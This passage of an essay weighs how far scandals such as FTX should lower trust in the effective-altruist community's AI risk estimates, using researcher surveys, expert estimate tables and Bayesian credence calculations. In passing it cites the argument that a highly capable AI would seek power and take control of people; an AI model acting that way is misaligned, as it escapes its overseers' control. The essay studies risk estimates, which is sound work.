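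The community's record on the pace of AI progress is respectable. People who took its short timelines seriously in 2022 were better prepared for the next three years than people who trusted the superforecasters. This counts against the idea that whatever went wrong with FTX also ruined the community's judgement about AI in general.

The forecasting record provides almost no evidence about the rest of an AI risk estimate. Benchmarks can't show whether a system far more capable than people would seek power or whether anyone could stop it, so a person could forecast every benchmark correctly for ten years and still be wildly wrong about extinction. Another commenter on the LessWrong post pointed out that nobody can grade the scenario's claims about alignment until something goes seriously wrong.

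### Surveys of AI researchers

Most people who build AI have never belonged to the community, so their opinions look like a natural check on its estimates and a possible source for a reader's fallback estimate. The largest survey of them is by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the survey took place in October 2023 and its questions were nearly identical to those asked in 2016 and 2022.

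The researchers had to imagine that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then divide 100% probability among five outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. The median probability for "extremely bad" outcomes, with human extinction as the example, was 5%. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave at least 5% to an extremely bad one.

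Small changes in wording changed the answers substantially. One group gave a median of 5% for AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Another group was asked the same question, but with people's inability to control AI as the cause, and gave a median of 10%. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more probable. The answers about dates were even less consistent. The researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but those asked when every occupation could be automated gave 2116. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* notes that earlier surveys had the same kind of gap.

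The researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey know how to build AI systems, but many had probably never tried to estimate the chance of extinction before. Their 5% estimate looks more like a way of saying "unlikely, but I can't rule it out" than the result of a calculation. Only about 15% of the researchers contacted responded. The organisers found similar response rates across most of the groups they could compare, but they couldn't check whether those who didn't respond were more or less worried about AI.

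Their dates are also unstable. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median year for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier. After ChatGPT appeared, researchers outside the community were moving quickly towards the community's view of timing.

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 took part. He asked how far they agreed with nine statements, and published no median probability of catastrophe. While 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so many respondents must have agreed with both. A reader's impression of expert opinion therefore depends heavily on which statement is quoted.

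The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a standing expert panel, LEAP, to forecast AI progress. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* objects to a LEAP question that offered scenarios for 2030. Even the "slow progress" scenario had robots making coffee and loading dishwashers in some homes, so respondents who expected less had no suitable answer. A forecast of progress also isn't a probability of catastrophe, since someone could expect AGI in 2035 and think it safe.

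### How independent the outsiders are

The table compares these estimates with two from people who worry more. One comes from 59 people who attended a 2026 summit of leaders in AI safety and existential risk. The other comes from a 2023 project in which the Forecasting Research Institute brought 11 worried experts together with 11 sceptics. Open Philanthropy paid for the project. According to the institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, Open Philanthropy staff and other effective altruists had recommended the worried experts.

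| Group | Outcome | Typical estimate | Known ties to the community |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | Very strong |
| Worried experts, 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20% | Strong, through recruitment |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extremely bad outcome, given machines that outperform people | 5% | Mostly weak |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% | Moderate |
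| Superforecasters in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | Weak |
| Sceptics, 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% | Unknown, but chosen for their low estimates |

The estimates are for different outcomes, and permanent disempowerment is easier to reach than extinction, but they broadly fall as ties to effective altruist and rationalist circles weaken. This pattern would appear if people in these circles copied each other's estimates and worried people were more likely to join. It would also appear if studying the arguments made people more worried. Field prefers this last explanation, because the respondents who knew least about AI safety concepts were also the least concerned. But the correlation he reports between knowing the term "instrumental convergence" and rejecting the view that the risks are overstated is only 0.23, which accounts for about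 5% of the variation. The causation may also run the other way, since people read more about a danger once they find it plausible.

Field's results do help show whether researchers outside the community merely absorbed its worries. Central to the community's case is instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. In Field's tables, 63% of respondents had never heard the term or had only heard of it. If the same people answered both questions, at least 40% of respondents thought that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks but didn't know the term. They may have met the idea under another name, in newspapers or films, and people can be "concerned" about a risk they consider very unlikely. Still, it is hard to argue that all of them got their opinion from LessWrong.

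Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI, are the outsiders people cite most often. In 2023 Hinton told reporters he used to think it would take 30 to 50 years or longer for AI to become more capable than people. He said he changed his mind while comparing language models with brains, because thousands of copies of one model can each learn something different and share it at once, which people can't do. That argument came from his own field. But when he explains why such a system might take control, he relies on the idea that it would seek power as a step towards its other goals, an argument Yudkowsky and Bostrom had made years earlier.

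Bengio has described a similar change. He had read *Human Compatible*, a 2019 book on the dangers of AI by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, but it didn't worry him enough to change his work until ChatGPT appeared. He then concluded that human-level AI could be years away instead of decades. Russell didn't come from the community either, though Open Philanthropy gave several million dollars to help start his research centre at Berkeley.

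Both men had heard the warnings and set them aside for years, so their later agreement is stronger evidence than a follower's. Their views are most independent of the community's on how soon advanced AI might arrive, where they used their own expertise, and less so on why it would be dangerous. But some of the argument that AI is dangerous is older than the community. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that people should at some stage expect machines to take control.

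A fair assessment also has to include the experts who looked at the same evidence and weren't persuaded. Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Bengio, who are both worried about the risk, but he puts it below 1%.

Some of the people who measure outside opinion aren't outsiders. Open Philanthropy has funded both AI Impacts and the Forecasting Research Institute. The ERA Fellowship, a Cambridge programme that trains AI safety researchers, funded Field's survey, and its fellows made up most of the safety researchers in his sample. They were only about 10 of the 111 respondents, so they can't have shifted the overall percentages much.

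Even without changing the data, a funder can influence which questions a survey asks and how the organisers describe the answers. But a funder committed to AI risk would hardly have wanted the superforecasters' figure of 0.38%, and the institute published it prominently. AI Impacts released its anonymised responses, so a sceptic can reanalyse them. It would help more if someone with no stake in AI safety or in AI companies repeated the survey, followed up with the researchers who didn't reply, and asked everyone where they had first heard that AI might be dangerous.

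## Calculate how much credence to shed

Nobody can score forecasts of extinction, so a reader has to decide how much the misconduct should lower her trust in the community, and how much she should lower her own credence as a result. She can calculate both after choosing four numbers. The numbers are mostly guesses, but the calculation shows which guesses matter and the most that a scandal could lower her credence.

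### Credence as a weighted average

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a report that puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. They think it would be naive to adopt that figure, because the people who wrote the report may have made a mistake. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the report's argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

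Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure.

A reader can use the same formula to decide how much to rely on a group of people. Let r be the probability that the community's reasoning about AI is reliable, a the estimate she would hold if it is, and b her fallback estimate. Then

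credence = ra + (1 − r)b

If a reader thinks the community is 70% likely to be reliable, and estimates the risk from AI at 10% if it is and 3% if it isn't, her overall credence is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 3% = 7.9%.

The 10% is the reader's own estimate on the assumption that the community reasons well, so it needn't match any published figure. The 3% corresponds to the listener's starting opinion in *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks*, where a source that answers at random doesn't change the listener's confidence. As the reader loses trust, her credence therefore moves towards 3%, rather than the 50% that the calibrationist's formula for the pilot would require.

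### Adding the misconduct

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observed misconduct is if the community's AI reasoning is unreliable than if it is reliable. By Bayes' theorem, the reader's new odds that the reasoning is reliable are her old odds divided by this ratio. A probability of 70% means odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33 to 1. If the ratio is 2, the odds fall to 1.17 to 1, a probability of 54%. Her credence in an AI catastrophe is then 0.54 × 10% + 0.46 × 3%, or about 6.8%.

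The table repeats this calculation for other ratios and for two readers with higher fallback estimates. All three readers start at r = 70% and a = 10%.

| Likelihood ratio | Probability that the community is reliable | Credence if b = 3% | Credence if b = 8% | Credence if b = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No misconduct | 70% | 7.9% | 9.4% | 13.0% |
| 1.2 | 66% | 7.6% | 9.3% | 13.4% |
| 2 | 54% | 6.8% | 9.1% | 14.6% |
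| 5 | 32% | 5.2% | 8.6% | 16.8% |
| No trust left | 0% | 3.0% | 8.0% | 20.0% |

The first reader can lose at most r(a − b), which is 0.7 × 7 = 4.9 percentage points, because complete distrust would return her to her fallback of 3%. A ratio of 100, which would be overwhelming evidence against the community, would leave her at 3.2%.

Moderate evidence, with a ratio of 2, lowers the probability of reliability by at most about 17 percentage points, whatever that probability was before, so this reader's credence falls by at most 1.2 points. The drop is smaller for people with firm opinions than for people in the middle. Someone who started 95% sure that the community was reliable would drop to 90%, and someone who started at 20% would drop to 11%. When Benjamin Todd listed the lessons he drew from FTX, he warned that they were relative to his starting point and that other people could reasonably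 move the other way.

Scott Alexander gives an example with the same structure in *Against Learning From Dramatic Events*. He imagines someone who, before COVID-19, is evenly split between two theories, one in which the chance of a laboratory leak causing a pandemic is 33% per decade and one in which it is 10%. If COVID then turns out to be a leak, the probability of the first theory rises from 50% to 76%, but the estimated risk per decade only rises from 21% to 27.5%. The estimate changes modestly because the two theories were only 23 points apart.

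### Readers with different fallbacks

The reader with a fallback of 8% has assessed the arguments herself and found most of them convincing. A ratio of 2 lowers her estimate from 9.4% to about 9.1%, and complete distrust of the community would lower it only to 8%. If the community trained her judgement, though, she may decide that a fallback of 5% is more honest. Her estimate would then start at 8.5%, and the same ratio would lower it to 7.7%.

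The reader with a fallback of 20% is more worried than the community. Perhaps she spent years at an AI company, thinks its managers are reckless, and had lowered her estimate because the community's was 10%. Evidence that the community reasons badly gives her less reason to defer to it, so her credence rises from 13% to 14.6%.

A reader who relies entirely on other people's estimates has to take her fallback from outsiders, who disagree. If she uses the superforecasters' median of roughly 0.4%, a ratio of 2 lowers her credence from 7.1% to 5.6%. If she uses the AI researchers' 5%, the same ratio lowers it from 8.5% to 7.7%. She would do well to spend at least as much time choosing the fallback as assessing the scandals.

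### How common scandals are among people who reason well

The likelihood ratio is the hardest number to choose. A scandal is strong evidence of poor reasoning only if groups that reason well seldom have one, so it makes sense to start with how often comparable groups have scandals.

Financial misconduct is fairly common. Dyck et al. estimate that 10% of large public corporations commit alleged securities fraud in an average year, with a 95% confidence interval from 7% to 14%. In an informal count of 115 signatories of the Giving Pledge, who promise to give away most of their wealth, about a quarter had faced accusations of financial misconduct, and 10% had a criminal conviction or a civil judgment against them. Only 1–2% of the start-ups worth over $100 million that came through the Y Combinator programme seem to have faced serious allegations of fraud. These figures cover different offences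 and different lengths of time, and some of the gap may exist because prosecutors and shareholders watch public companies more closely.

If each major donor has a 10% chance of committing a serious financial offence, a movement with two such donors has a 19% chance that at least one is an offender. It would run that risk even if it reasoned perfectly about AI. Fraud on the scale of FTX is much rarer, but the size of FTX's fraud mostly reflects how much money customers had deposited. The leaders' reported dismissal of the warnings about Alameda is better evidence about the community.

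Researchers misbehave too. *How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research?* (Fanelli, 2009), a meta-analysis, found that about 2% of scientists admitted having fabricated, falsified or modified data or results at least once. At that rate, a field of 10,000 scientists would contain about 200 who would admit to it, and probably others who wouldn't. Few people would conclude from one exposed fabricator that the whole field is unreliable.

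Alexander makes this argument about sexual harassment. He guesses that 10% of people have harassed someone, so a community of 10,000 probably contains about 1,000 harassers. Anyone who already knew this would learn almost nothing about the community from a newspaper story about one of them. He adds that some of the 1,000 will have done something especially bad, that any movement will mishandle at least one complaint, and that journalists can choose whose scandals to publicise.

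This is a good reason to put the ratio for a single report of harassment close to 1, but a weaker reason to ignore the pattern in how organisations responded. If one charity mishandles one complaint in twenty and another mishandles half, both will eventually get a bad headline. To tell them apart, a reader would need to know how many complaints each charity received and what happened to the ones that didn't make the news.

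Alexander, an effective altruist who admits to being defensive about FTX, warns against drawing strong lessons from one disaster. After FTX, people told effective altruists to call out a deceptive chief executive quickly, even without proof, but after the OpenAI board crisis people told them never to do so without conclusive proof. He allows several exceptions, however. One event can justify a big change of mind if the person had thought it nearly impossible, or if it exposes a deeper flaw in how they understood the situation. Someone who had assumed that effective altruists would see through a dishonest ally should therefore change their mind about that more than someone who hadn't.

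### How much of the fault carries over

Even a very unusual scandal is relevant to an AI risk estimate only through a fault common to both. Suppose the fault is too much trust in impressive allies, and that a group with it has a 30% chance of a major scandal in ten years, compared with 10% for a group without it.

If the fault carries over only weakly to AI reasoning, perhaps 60% of groups with unreliable AI reasoning have it, compared with 40% of groups with reliable AI reasoning. The fault triples the chance of a scandal, from 10% to 30%. The chance of a scandal is then 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 10% = 22% in an unreliable group and 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 10% = 18% in a reliable one, so the likelihood ratio is only 22/18, or about 1.2.

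With strong carry-over, the shares might be 90% and 10%. The next table shows the ratio in both cases and how it changes if groups without the fault have scandals less often.

| Chance of a scandal without the fault | Ratio with weak carry-over (60% and 40%) | Ratio with strong carry-over (90% and 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| 2% | 1.4 | 5.7 |

With weak carry-over, the ratio can't exceed 60/40, or 1.5, even if groups without the fault never had scandals. A critic who wants a ratio of 5 must therefore show that the fault is closely tied to how people reason about AI; more details about the fraud won't help. The studies of carry-over between fields mostly found modest links, and none tested AI forecasts. For FTX, a ratio between 1.2 and 2 seems reasonable.

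Evidence from the AI work itself could justify a higher ratio because it doesn't depend on carry-over. If people at several AI risk organisations showed that their managers had suppressed pessimistic reviews of their own forecasts, that would be stronger evidence than everything Bankman-Fried did.

### How much a direct record already settles

Someone who can judge a source by its full record, like the patient with the hospital's figures, should use a ratio of 1. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn, 2019) calls this method outcome-based and gives the example of pregnancy tests. Anyone can count how often a test was right once it is obvious who was pregnant.

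A partial forecasting record can also help. Suppose a reader thinks that the community's good forecasts of AI progress were three times as probable if its AI reasoning is reliable as if it is not. Her odds that the reasoning is reliable rise from 7 to 3 to 7 to 1, and her credence rises from 7.9% to 9.1%. Misconduct that is twice as probable if the reasoning is unreliable then lowers her credence to 8.4%, a loss of 0.7 percentage points, compared with 1.1 without the record.

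That probably gives the record too much credit, because it covers only the pace of AI progress. She could instead estimate the timing and the danger separately. Say she gives AGI a 50% chance whether or not the community is reliable, and puts the chance of catastrophe after AGI at 20% if it is reliable and 6% if it isn't. Her overall credence is again 7.9%, and a ratio of 2 again lowers it to 6.8%. The good record on timing doesn't make the drop smaller, because her trust in the community affects only her estimate of the danger.

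### Which inputs are guesses

All four inputs, including the 10% and 3% used here, are guesses, but evidence can narrow some more than others. Surveys of outsiders limit which fallback a reader can reasonably choose. Comparable groups give some idea of how common scandals are. Nobody has measured carry-over to AI forecasts or how often arguments like those for AI risk turn out to be sound.

Ord and his co-authors tried to find a minimum for the last of these. One analysis of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so serious flaws must be more common than that. In a sample of papers from Nature and the British Medical Journal, about 11% of statistical results contained errors. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific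 Research* (2017) applies error statistics in a similar way to the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared could destroy the Earth. It suggests something like a one in 10 or one in 100 chance that the collider's safety assessment was in error.

A 30% chance that the community's reasoning is unreliable isn't excessive, because people who forecast AI risk lack the well-tested theories that physicists can rely on. Ord and colleagues recommend estimating the chance that reasoning is reliable by multiplying the probabilities that the background theory is adequate, that the model built on it is adequate, and that the calculations are correct. A reader who chose 80%, 90% and 97% would get about 70%, which leaves about a 30% chance that the reasoning is unreliable.

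The misconduct bears mainly on the first of those parts. Members of an insular group can share a mistaken theory of how AI systems come to have goals, but anyone can check their multiplication. If a ratio of 2 applies only to the theory, its probability falls from 80% to 67%, and the product falls from 70% to 58%. The reader ends up at 7.1%, slightly above the 6.8% she reached by applying the ratio to everything at once.

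Her estimate of the danger if the community is right affects the result most. If she replaces 10% with 20%, she starts at 14.9%, and a ratio of 2 lowers that to 12.2%. She is still far more worried than someone who chose 10% and never heard about the scandals.

### Todd's proportional rule

Todd suggested a simpler method in the argument that he described but didn't accept. People who lose faith in effective altruists' judgement could move away from all of the movement's contrarian positions, in proportion to how far each one is from conventional wisdom. If the conventional estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe is 3% and a reader's is 7.9%, shrinking the 4.9-point gap by a tenth would lower her estimate to 7.4%.

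Todd didn't say how large the fraction should be, but the reader can calculate it from the weighted average. Her distance from her fallback is r(a − b), and the misconduct lowers only r, so the distance shrinks in the same proportion as r. With a ratio of 2, r falls from 70% to 54%, and the distance shrinks by 23%, whatever a and b are. It shrinks by 6% with a ratio of 1.2 and by 55% with a ratio of 5.

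The two methods give exactly the same result if the reader's fallback is the conventional view and she trusts the community equally on every subject. Someone who took all her opinions about AI, pandemics and charity from effective altruists without examining them would nearly meet both conditions.

The two methods give different results for someone who has examined the arguments. The reader with a fallback of 8% should fall from 9.4% to 9.1%. Under Todd's rule, she would instead shrink her distance from a conventional view of 3% by 23% and fall to 7.9%. That is just below what she would believe if she had never heard of the community, so the rule would make her give up conclusions she reached without the community's help.

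The rule also treats all unusual positions alike. Many effective altruists hold the unconventional view that a donation to distribute malaria nets does far more good than a typical donation, but that view rests on randomised trials of the nets, and FTX gives hardly any reason to doubt those trials. A reader should move her opinion about nets toward the conventional one by much less than her opinion about AI, even if both are equally far from what most people think.

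The result also depends on how she measures the gap. Moving 23% of the way from 7.9% to 3% gives 6.8% if she measures in percentage points, but 6.3% if she uses the logarithm of the odds, as many forecasters do. Percentage points are the right measure here because the formula for credence averages two probabilities.

### Common mistakes

Critics and defenders can both get the arithmetic wrong, and their errors don't all skew the result in the same direction. The table shows how four mistakes change the result for a reader who starts at r = 70% and a = 10% and thinks the right likelihood ratio is 2.

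| Mistake | Credence with the mistake | Correct credence | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting three linked scandals as separate evidence | 4.6% | 6.8% | Too low |
| Treating lost confidence as low probability | 5.4% | 6.8% | Too low |
| Assuming that the error runs upward | 6.8% | 14.6% | Too low |
| Using a fallback that came from the community | 9.1% | 6.8% | Too high |

The fraud at FTX, the leaders' trust in Bankman-Fried and the weak oversight at Effective Ventures all involve him and many of the same people. Someone who gives each a ratio of 2 and multiplies them gets 8, which is far too high if one misplaced friendship explains all three. She should ask how much more probable the second failure is in an unreliable community than in a reliable one, given that the first has happened. If the second and third each have a ratio of only 1.1, the combined ratio is about 2.4 and her credence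 is 6.4%. Leverage had different members and different problems, so its failure is closer to independent evidence, but it is also weaker evidence about the people who produced the AI estimates.

A reader who treats lost confidence as low probability multiplies the community's 10% estimate by the 54% chance that the community is reliable, and gets 5.4%. The reader has left out the 46% chance that the community reasons badly, and so has assumed that AI is completely safe in that case.

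Someone who assumes that the community's estimate is too high picks a lower fallback without any evidence for it. In the table, the reader's honest fallback is 20%, but she uses 3% because she assumes that discredited alarmists must have exaggerated. Her final estimate is less than half what it should be.

Defenders are more likely to make the last mistake. A reader may look for an outside opinion, find an article with an estimate of 8%, and not notice that its writer took the figure from someone in the community. If a truly independent fallback would have been 3%, she lowers her credence by only 0.3 percentage points when she should have lowered it by 1.1.

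Years without a scandal are also evidence. In Alexander's example, a decade without a laboratory leak lowers the probability of the more alarming theory from 50% to 42%. Likewise, each organisation in the community that handled its money and complaints properly slightly raises the odds that the community is reliable. A reader who counts only scandals will always revise her trust downwards.

### Reliable, unreliable and in between

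The model's biggest weakness is that it treats groups as either reliable or unreliable, when most are somewhere in between. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that the community reasons well, a 40% chance that it reasons moderately well and a 10% chance that it reasons badly, and that she would put the risk at 10%, 6.5% and 3% respectively. Her credence is 7.9%, as before. If the misconduct is twice as probable in a group that reasons badly as in one that reasons well, and one and a half times as probable in a moderate group, her credence falls to 7.3%. That is about half the fall with only two possibilities, because much of the probability she takes away from good reasoning goes to moderate reasoning.

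An unreliable source can still be informative. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too heavy is useful to anyone who knows about the error. Similarly, if a community always exaggerates, readers should correct its figure for the exaggeration rather than return to their fallback.

Suppose a reader would normally accept the community's 10% estimate but thinks it may be biased by a factor of three in the odds. The right figure is 3.6% if the community exaggerates the danger and 25% if it understates it. She gives 60% to no bias and 20% to a bias in each direction, so her credence is 11.7%. If the misconduct makes both kinds of bias twice as probable relative to no bias, her credence rises to 12.4%, because correcting 10% upwards changes it by more percentage points than correcting it downwards by the same factor. If the misconduct makes only exaggeration twice as probable relative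 to no bias, her credence falls to 10.4%.

Ord and his co-authors discuss the related objection that extra uncertainty could just as easily lower a probability as raise it. They accept this in general, but point out that if an argument concludes that a disaster is extremely unlikely, almost any alternative estimate will be higher. A 10% risk is too large for that reasoning to show whether the true figure is higher or lower, so a critic needs evidence about the direction of the bias. The fact that people worried about AI risk are more likely to enter the field is such evidence, but it doesn't depend on the scandals.

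The model also treats the community's reliability as independent of what it claims, but people trust a source less when it says something they find hard to believe. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) compares two text messages asking for money, one from a relative and one from an acquaintance. The recipient may worry about the relative but suspect that the acquaintance's message is a scam. A reader who finds a 10% chance of catastrophe absurd will similarly doubt anyone who believes it.

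It isn't necessarily irrational to judge a source by whether it agrees with you. von Sydow and colleagues study a formula by the philosopher Erik Olsson that updates a person's belief in a claim and her trust in its source together. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to the claim that AI is extremely dangerous, and expects a certain source to be right about two times in three. The source then says that AI is extremely dangerous. With the starting distribution of trust they use in their simulations, her belief rises from 10% to 18% and her trust falls from 67% to 55%. She would be counting the community's alarming opinions twice if she then cited them as a further reason to distrust it.

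The researchers simulated groups of 50 people who talked to each other and revised their trust in this way. These groups moved towards the truth faster at first than groups with fixed levels of trust, but more of them became stuck in opposing camps, because people who distrusted a source enough began to take its reports as evidence for the opposite view. The simulated people had no motives or loyalties, so readers who dislike neither AI nor effective altruists could presumably get stuck in the same way.

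A source that loses trust by making an unlikely claim can regain it when independent sources agree. Madsen and co-authors test a model in which trust follows this U-shaped path in some circumstances. Suppose each source is equally likely to be perfectly accurate or to answer at random, and the claim initially has a 10% probability of being true. After one source endorses the claim, the probability that this source is accurate falls from 50% to 17%. Agreement from a second independent source raises that probability to 33%, and agreement from a third returns it to 50%. By this reasoning, a reader who distrusts the community because its views sound extreme should trust it more when people like Geoffrey Hinton come to share those views, but only to the extent that they reached them independently.

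Finally, learning about the misconduct may change the two estimates that the reader averages. If her fallback estimate assumes that regulators and boards will restrain reckless AI companies, she may want to raise it a little, because nobody restrained Bankman-Fried in time. If she raises it from 3% to 4% and uses a ratio of 2, her credence falls from 7.9% to 7.2%, a drop of 0.7 points instead of 1.1.
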